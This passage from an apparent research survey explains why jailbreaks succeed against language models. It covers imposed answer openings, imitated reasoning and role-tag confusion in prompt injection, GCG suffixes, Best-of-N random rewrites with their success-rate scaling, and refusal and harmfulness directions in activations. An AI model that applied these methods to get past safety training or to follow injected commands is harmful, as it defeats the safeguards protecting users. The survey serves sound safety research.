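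Newer training methods try to spread the decision to answer or refuse over more of the model's output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer and made models more resistant to imposed openings. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for long conversations, has the model write an assessment before it commits to answering or refusing. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, so no single opening phrase decides the outcome.

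Shallow training explains why an imposed opening gets past a refusal. Part of what happens next is a competition, found by Deng and colleagues, between the model's safety heads and its continuation heads. To learn what the safety heads do, the researchers had models answer harmful requests with an acceptance word and harmless ones with a refusal word, so that a model could identify harm without refusing. Llama normally identified 89.0% of harmful requests, but only 51.5% with its safety heads switched off, so these heads help it recognise harm. Switching off the corresponding heads in Qwen2.5 made no difference to recognition, and they seem to control the refusal itself.

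Deng and colleagues then used this competition to build a defence. At each step they ran the model once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads, then shifted its predictions towards those of the second run and away from those of the third. On one benchmark, the attack's success rate against Llama fell from 58% to 10%. With randomly chosen heads it fell only to 53%, so the choice of heads mattered. But they generated only 32 tokens per reply, enough to see whether the model starts to answer but not whether it later stops. They also tested only one kind of attack on two small models, so the same heads may not be involved when an attacker uses invented examples, for instance.

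### Text that sounds like the model

Invented exchanges and imposed openings both pass off an attacker's words as the assistant's. Chat models guard against this with tags that mark each piece of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool, the assistant or the model's private reasoning. The instruction hierarchy depends on these tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models identify a speaker by the tags or by how the text sounds.

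In ordinary conversations, the tags around a piece of text nearly always match its style. Text inside reasoning tags sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations might learn the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each passage of web text in all five kinds of tag in turn. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations.

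They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they wrongly put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe had been trained only on tags, but it responded to style, even when the tags conflicted with it. This means that style and tags affect the activations in much the same way.

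That was a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags. In four models, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and no more than 20% as tool text.

The researchers tested whether this confusion affects safety by placing an imitation of the model's private reasoning in a message from someone else. The attack succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The rate was between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models and over 80% on the other three.

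Ye and colleagues then had a language model remove the style from the imitated text but keep the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Even if the rewriting made the argument less convincing, that probably doesn't explain the fall, because absurd arguments had worked about as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). The probe scored the imitations 79% as reasoning, higher than the models' real reasoning at 68%, and the rewritten versions 29%.

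The probe's score also predicted success. Attacks in the lowest-scoring group worked 9% of the time, and those in the highest worked 90% of the time. Half of these attempts were the rewritten versions, so this partly repeats the previous result. Ye and colleagues also ran a more informative test, on prompt injection. They hid one fixed command in web pages that an AI agent had to summarise, and varied only the surrounding text, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. These experiments changed the text rather than the activations, so another feature of the text might have affected both the score and the behaviour.

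Besides style, a text's position and the type of task can also stand in for a tag. Ye and colleagues found that text scored lower as system text the later it came in the prompt, and that inserting real system tags didn't help. They cite a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues (not the team that replaced "okay" with "chicken") that training a model to keep roles apart can teach it to rely on position or task type. Suppose that in every training prompt the system message comes first and asks for a translation, and the user's message is the text to translate. The model can get everything right without the tags by obeying whatever comes first, or whatever asks for a translation. An attacker can exploit either shortcut.

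Tags do affect how models respond. The marker that brought refusals back in *Any-Depth Alignment* is a tag, and it had a large effect. Models may use tags to decide when to start a new reply while still identifying the speaker mostly by style.

### Which of these are accidents?

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a model's intended ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and nobody has traced the attack to a misleading cue in the training data. Developers can reduce the attack without giving up this ability. After Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model, it stopped following examples of insults but still learned puzzles from examples. Before that training, the model had little reason to learn which examples it shouldn't follow, so the attack is more a case of mismatched generalisation than an accidental association.

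Escalation probably belongs with it, because a model has to use its earlier answers to hold a conversation. But if the attack depends on the mild wording of the last message, it has more in common with the rewording attacks.

Shallow refusal is harder to classify. Models are meant to continue a text from its opening, and a user who writes the first line of a letter wants the model to continue in a similar way. But no developer wanted a model that would finish a harmful answer if someone else started it. The training data link refusal to the beginning of a reply because of how people happen to write refusals. Qi and colleagues found that changing the opening changed the behaviour, found a matching pattern in the model's predictions, and reduced the problem by adding examples to the training data in which the refusal comes later in the reply. As with the past-tense attack, though, the success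 of the extra training doesn't establish the cause.

Role confusion is the strongest evidence for an accidental association. Style is a poor guide to who wrote something because anybody can imitate it, but it matches the tags in nearly all of the conversations that models learn from. Removing the style changed both the models' behaviour and the probe's scores. The evidence still lacks a retraining experiment in which reasoning-like text often appears in users' messages and the model learns to treat it as the user's. Ackerman and Panickssery's work with made-up labels comes close, since it put fake assistant replies inside the user's text and the model learned to stop imitating them.

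The link between style and role may also have been useful at first. Most pretraining text has no role tags, so a model has to infer who is speaking largely from how the text is written. Post-training then added role tags, but these almost always matched the style, so training did very little to make the model rely on the tags instead.

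## Why do meaningless strings and random changes work?

The jailbreaks described so far use meaningful language, such as a milder word, a character, a reason or an example. Two other kinds don't seem to. One adds a string that looks like nonsense, and the other repeatedly garbles the request at random until a version gets an answer.

### Optimised strings

The best-known method for finding such strings is GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A model that begins its reply agreeably tends to go on and answer, so GCG runs an automated search for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added after a harmful request. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the result can be a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation.

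A string found for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied why some strings work on far more requests than others. They made 1,200 strings for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each using a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

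The researchers first looked for how a string affects the reply. A few marker tokens separate the user's message from the reply. When the researchers stopped the model's attention heads from carrying information from the string to those markers, nearly every successful attack failed. For most strings, the block still stopped more than 60% of attacks when the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves, so the attacks did not fail only because that opening was lost. The researchers also copied what attention had added at the markers in a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

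Next, they measured how much of the information reaching the last marker came from the string:

$$D_{\text{string}} = \frac{\langle y_{\text{string}},\, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is everything attention adds to the last marker's activation at one layer, and $y_{\text{string}}$ is the part that comes from the string. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1, so if the string scores 0.8, the other parts share the remaining 0.2.

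The GCG strings had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as other additions, including irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten instructions to begin the reply agreeably. In some layers, almost all of the contribution came from the string rather than the harmful request. Across 350 strings, the dominance score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests a string worked on. The relationship also held among attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

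If dominance causes the jailbreak, reducing it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers and cut them to a tenth of their size. They tested this on prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time, and on two ordinary benchmarks:

| Model | Attack success | Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
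|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

This is good causal evidence, though the models are small and the strings weren't designed to get around the defence. The dominance score measures how much a string contributes, but not what it contributes or why the model gives so much weight to a meaningless string.

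### Regularities or quirks?

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem in image classifiers, where changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. The change may exploit a real regularity in the training data that people can't see, or it may exploit a quirk of one trained network. A jailbreak string would rely on an unintended learned association only under the first explanation, because under the second the training data would contain no link for the model to learn.

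In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise from regularities in the data. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, picked a wrong class for each photograph, and altered its pixels slightly until a trained network chose that class. They then relabelled the photograph with the wrong class. To a person, the new dataset looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as dogs labelled as cats.

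The researchers trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the wrong classes at random, and still got 43.7% right when every class had a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content of the photographs consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give about 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real classes, such as cats, because the network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless changes. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns.

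Some changes also exploit the quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes made in the usual way fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the network-specific changes, the network trained on the relabelled images got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all changes that fool networks exploit regularities, and that the result strengthened the link between useful patterns and transfer to other networks.

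The patterns may be less general than they first appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns lost most of their usefulness when networks learned from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. Li and colleagues call them shortcuts tied to one way of training. A jailbreak that exploited such a shortcut would still rely on an unintended association, because the model learned the shortcut from its data.

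A third explanation is that networks store more features than they have room to keep apart, so a small change aimed at one can disturb another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made toy networks more or less robust by changing how much their features overlapped. They also found evidence, though less direct, in one image classifier, and they write that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism.

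### The evidence from language models

The best evidence for regularities in language models comes from strings that nobody designed to cause harm. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, collected harmless questions and had a model rewrite the answers as poems or as lists of points. They then searched for strings that would produce each format and added them to harmful requests. The list string succeeded on 67.8% of requests to Llama 2 and 88.3% of those to Mistral 7B. The poem string succeeded on 66.8% of requests to Mistral but none of those to Llama 2, even though it made Llama 2 write poems for most harmless prompts.

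Lists of points may trigger compliance because they usually appear in helpful answers. But the search used only helpful answers, so the strings could have encoded "answer the question" along with the format. The poem string is evidence against the second explanation, because it failed on Llama 2 even though the search for it also used helpful answers. A useful control would be to ask for a list in plain English and see whether refusals fall by as much.

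Zhao and colleagues also studied strings optimised to jailbreak models. Some gave harmless answers a recognisable style, such as that of a basic programming lesson, but others had no effect that the researchers could identify.

Text that looks like nonsense can mean something to a model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two small models to garble short passages about invented subjects, then asked other models questions about them. GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly from the garbled text, compared with 98% from the original and 61% from a version with shuffled words and added symbols. The garbled versions kept many of the original words, though, and the models seem to have picked those out and ignored the rest. We therefore can't infer much from this result about a jailbreak string that has no readable original.

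*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 13 open models and found that strings transfer unreliably between them. This is less transfer than we would expect if the strings exploit regularities, since they should then usually work on other models trained on similar text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks in general transfer better between models that represent harmless prompts similarly, which suggests that models share some weaknesses.

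Within a single model, whether a string works on other requests depends more on its general effect than on the subject of the request it was made for. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 strings for each of four models. The strings that worked on new requests were mainly those that pushed activations furthest from the refusal direction, along which a model's tendency to refuse rises or falls. Similarity between the old and new requests made little difference, and some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These strings evidently weaken refusal in general, but either a regularity or a quirk could have that effect.

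Models trained on the same data provide some evidence that jailbreak strings exploit quirks of individual models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that a new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation between two models' weaknesses from 0.984 to 0.811. The correlation is still high, though, and the prompts came from public benchmarks rather than from a search. A more direct test would optimise strings on one of these models and try them on another. Strings that exploit regularities in the data should mostly work on both models, while those that exploit a quirk should mostly fail on the second. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two, and none of these studies traced a jailbreak string to a pattern in a model's training data.

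### Random changes and repeated tries

An attacker can make random changes to a request without searching through the model's internals. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a program scrambled some letters of a request, changed others and varied the capitals, keeping the text readable. It sent new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit. With a limit of 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the same requests when they were sent once, unaltered. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, though they counted incomplete answers as successes.

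Much of this success comes from repeated tries. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, and over a 99% chance in 500.

Attack success rates over a whole benchmark rise much more slowly than that, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose a benchmark has two requests. One succeeds on 10% of tries and the other on 0.01%, for an average of about 5%:

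| Tries | Easy request | Hard request | Average of the two | If both succeeded on 5% of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After 100 tries the easy request has almost certainly succeeded, and any further rise in the average has to come from the hard one.

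### From a power law to a trap model

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law in the number of tries, $N$:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

From only the first 1,000 tries, this predicted the text attack's success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how such a curve could arise. Each request's failure rate falls exponentially with more tries, as in the table, but the average across requests follows a power law if the benchmark contains enough requests with very small chances of success.

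Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve isn't really a power law. His trap model borrows from the physics of glass, where particles escape from traps of different depths. A try succeeds with probability

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The barrier $\alpha$ belongs to the request and stays the same for every version of it. The second barrier, $\eta$, is different for each random version, and $T$ is the randomness setting used to pick tokens. With $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 1$, a version with $\eta = 3$ succeeds 0.7% of the time and one with $\eta = 0.5$ succeeds 8.2% of the time.

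Averaging over all versions of a request gives it a single overall barrier, $E$, and a success rate of $e^{-E}$ per try. The share of requests that survive $N$ tries is then roughly

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \text{average over requests of } e^{-N e^{-E}}$$

In Biroli's data, the barriers roughly followed a bell curve. A bell curve has too few extremely hard requests to sustain a power law, so the failure rate should fall faster and faster as $N$ grows.

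He found that the failure rate fell faster than a power law, $N^{-\nu}$, as the number of tries $N$ grew. The exponent $\nu$, which is constant in a power law, rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Doubling the number of tries cuts the failure rate by about 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. There were hints of this in the earlier study, where the power law consistently underestimated the final success rate on the models that were easiest to break.

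Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually changes from a power law to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the benchmark. With only 400 requests, nearly all the remaining failures are eventually on the hardest one, and failures on a single request fall exponentially. When he used fewer requests, the change came sooner.

The trap model, fitted to 100 random versions of each request, predicted the failure rates of two Qwen models at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. An alternative model that assumes a power law was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

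Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the input instead of changing its letters. His main judge was also poor. In a blind check on one model, people agreed with only 14% of the judge's decisions that a response was harmful. The predictions still held with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the success rates.

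### Success without a cue

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible, so repeated sampling can succeed even if the model has learned no link between a cue and compliance. Hughes and colleagues raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% to about 19% by sending each request 500 times unchanged.

Over 500 tries, random changes succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original text, depending on the model. This could happen just because some versions succeed far more often than others, even if the successful ones have no feature in common. For example, if the original request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, sending it 100 times gives a 1% chance of success. If 1% of random versions succeed half the time and the rest never do, trying 100 random versions gives a 39% chance.

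Hughes and colleagues favour this explanation. When they sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the answers were harmful. The successful prompts were therefore much better than a typical version, but their first success also depended heavily on chance. Biroli found that a probe on one model's activations could predict, before the model began to answer, much of the difference in success between versions of the same request. Some versions therefore do weaken refusal more than others.

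Some of those versions might work for a reason seen earlier: scrambling an alarming word can weaken the model's response to it. A researcher could test this by scrambling only the alarming words in some prompts and the same number of letters in only the neutral words in others. If both worked equally well, the attack wouldn't depend on the alarming words. If scrambling the alarming words worked much better, the random changes would work partly by rewording the request, but more slowly than rewording it deliberately.

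## Do the families share one mechanism inside the model?

Scrambled letters, a persona and a hundred invented exchanges are very different inputs, but each can stop the same model from refusing. They may all change the same thing in the model's activations, in which case one correction inside the model could block them all. Or each family may work through a different mechanism, and a defence against one would not stop the others.

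### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the best-known case for a single mechanism. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and saved the activations at the marker tokens between the instruction and the reply. Then they subtracted the average activation for the harmless instructions, $N$, from the average for the harmful ones, $H$:

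$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$, and $r$ is the refusal direction. Each combination of layer and marker gives a different $r$, so the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

They tested it by removing it from the model's activations and by adding it. With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, the two changes are

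$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + r$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If harmful instructions average (6, 4) and harmless ones average (2, 1), their difference $r$ is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's position along this direction, $\hat{r} \cdot h$, is above 5. A harmful request at (7, 4) has position 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, so the model refuses it. Removing the direction moves the request to (0.6, −0.8), which has position 0, and the model answers. A harmless request at (1, 2) has position 2. Adding $r$ moves it to (5, 5), which has position 7, and the model refuses.

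The real models behaved much like this. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model from each of the five families, removal changed scores on general knowledge, science and maths by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so the drop in refusals wasn't due to general damage to the models.

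One result fit the idea of a single direction less well. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system message, but to only 22.6% with its default one, so something else was evidently still preventing harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects activations along the refusal direction, though with only one optimised string on one small Qwen model. Without the string, the activations for 128 harmful requests pointed strongly along the direction. Adding the string made them look much like those for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the string, which fits the later finding that such strings dominate attention.

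The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. In the yoga answer, the model both refused and described yoga as harmful, so the direction could represent refusal, danger or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which. Their models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other can't separate two properties that nearly always occur together. Researchers still use the method, sometimes with different groups of prompts. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused.

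### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from averages. They adjusted a random direction until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, while answers to harmless requests stayed the same. The new directions had fewer side effects. Removing the older kind of direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8% to 47.8%, while removing the new kind lowered it to 51.4%. The older direction therefore seems to include something besides refusal.

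They also found cones of directions that control refusal. In two dimensions, a cone is a wedge. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does every mixture of the two in non-negative amounts, then the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the toy example is one of infinitely many that would have worked. The cones they found in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models had up to five dimensions. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers.

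The directions in a cone might still be different ways of changing the same mechanism. Even if two directions are at right angles, removing one can weaken the other in later layers, because each layer mixes what it receives. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that met a stricter test of independence, in which removing one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once produced more harmful answers, and removing four was more effective than removing the original refusal direction.

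This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on one direction alone. It's less clear whether jailbreaks use the other directions, because a search can find directions that matter only when a researcher interferes with them. To check, the researchers optimised strings to suppress one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the researchers had to design the strings to do it.

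*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions are more similar to each other than to the rest. But steering a model along any of these directions produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, along with other features that affect the style of the refusal.

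### Recognising harm without refusing

To test whether models represent harm and refusal separately, researchers need prompts whose harmfulness doesn't match whether the model refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. The paper compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the marker tokens that follow it.

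At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the markers that follow the instruction, they were closer to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the earlier position had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to the refusal direction.

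Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. The model normally answered "No", and adding the refusal direction didn't change that, but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

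The directions clearly do different things, but the second half of the result is ambiguous. "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. The refusal direction could have made the model treat the cake as more dangerous and still produced "No" by making that word more likely. Adding the direction also produced "No" when the request was harmful and the right answer was "Certainly". A reader raised a similar problem in a comment on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the direction may mostly trigger words of refusal, and that models may not represent "declining to answer" as a more general idea.

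A probe that measures harm at the end of an instruction could also be detecting how the sentence ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the instruction's last token explained the model's position along the harm direction. After controlling for the last token, harm measurements still had a correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models with the same training recipe, about the same as for refusal. The cake test is less open to this objection because it measures the effect of changing the activations.

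If harm and refusal are separate signals, a jailbroken model may still register that a request is harmful. Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness signal. Similarly, models in the role-play and low-resource-language experiments distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but answered both.

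Developers could use the surviving signal to detect jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it that correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

Not every jailbreak leaves the signal intact. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal while a model read three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
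|---|---|---|
| DAN, the persona with no rules | Stays high | Falls |
| PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request | Falls | Stays active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Falls | Falls |

These are three different routes to a harmful answer. PAIR is the hardest to explain with a single refusal direction, because the model answers even though its refusal signal is active. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong once the model was already writing a compliant answer. This fits the earlier finding that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

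### One correction for many jailbreaks

The most direct way to test for a shared mechanism is to correct for one jailbreak and see whether the correction stops others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they averaged the difference that the jailbreak made to a model's activations:

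$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\big]$$

$D$ is a set of 282 requests, and $h$ is the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. For example, if persona jailbreaks usually move a request's activation from (7, 4) to (3, 2), their vector is (−4, −2), and subtracting it moves the activation back to (7, 4).

The vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models, were much less similar to the rest.

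Next, the researchers took prompts that had already succeeded and subtracted vectors from the model's activations while it answered. The table gives the share of prompts that still worked on five of the seven models, averaged over all pairings of vectors and jailbreak types, including each type with its own vector. For the third column, they first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction.

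| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. Even the vector from optimised strings blocked every attack on three of the models. A random vector also stopped 20% to 43% of the attacks, but often by making the answers drift off topic, while the jailbreak vectors usually produced a refusal.

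Most of the shared effect comes from harmfulness, except in MPT. Jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal, and subtracting a jailbreak vector raises it. Without their harmfulness component, the vectors worked much less well, though still better than random ones. The researchers computed the harmfulness direction fairly carefully, using harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the same words.

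However, the jailbreaks that weakened the harmfulness signal most weren't the most successful. Poems were among those that weakened it most, but they worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, one persona attack weakened it much less but worked on about 96% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that weakening the signal is a central part of how jailbreaks work but not the only part. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings, since a jailbreak can weaken the signal and still leave it well above the level of a harmless request.

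The size of the effect also calls for some caution, because a correction that made a model refuse everything would stop every jailbreak too. Subtracting the vectors did lower scores on a general knowledge test, by up to 2.8 points for the Vicuna and MPT models and up to 5 for the Llama models. The correction worked almost perfectly on Qwen but lowered its score by 16 points.

A more basic problem is that a fix that works against several attacks doesn't show that they share a cause. Strengthening a model's harmfulness signal could restore refusal no matter how the jailbreak had weakened it. The same caution applies to *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), which reports that three kinds of attack all reduce the model's attention to the harmful request.

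### Predicting success across 35 methods

If all jailbreaks changed a prompt's activations in the same way, a probe trained on some attack methods should predict success for others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

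Probe accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two when the test used methods included in training. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method often fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing. The simplest probe averaged 79% on Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. Its averages on the other four models ranged from 41% on Qwen2.5 7B to 64% on Llama 3.2 3B. More complex probes, which could learn patterns other than a single direction, also performed poorly on omitted methods.

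Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt. But their probes could have failed on new methods even if all the methods worked in the same way. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well in training by recognising the method and predicting its usual result, which wouldn't help with a new method. The shared signal might also sit at a different level for each method, as the harmfulness scores did for different languages, and a probe with a fixed threshold would miss it. Measuring how well the probes ranked prompts within the method left out of training would help to rule out this second explanation. The researchers also note that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

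Their next experiment suggests that the methods do have something in common. They used the probes to shift a model's activations while it answered 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Without a shift, the model complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Shifts based on a small neural network raised this to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, depending on their direction, while shifts based on the simplest probe raised it to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%. What the probes had learned from jailbreaks therefore also affected prompts without them, but a single linear direction didn't capture it well.

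The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ball and colleagues changed activations in the middle of the model, near the point where refusal is determined, and found that one change works against many attacks. Kirch and colleagues looked for a common sign in the prompts and mostly didn't find one. Both results are possible if the families act on different things, such as the wording, the speaker or the apparent task, but end up affecting the same few signals that control refusal. The three routes in *HARC* are also consistent with this explanation. But all of these experiments used fairly small open models, and neither of the two larger comparisons provides much evidence about gradual escalation, which Ball and colleagues left out along with other multi-turn attacks.

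### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averaging over hundreds of prompts can hide differences between them. LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's May 2026 method, avoids this by explaining each jailbreak separately.

It compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into features that people can often interpret, supplies the list of possible changes. For every token and every feature, LOCA estimates how much closer the model's first word would get to its first word for the plain request if that feature had the same strength as in the plain request. It makes the best change, recalculates and repeats. Each change has the form

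$$\tilde{h} = h + v\,(v \cdot h_{\text{plain}} - v \cdot h)$$

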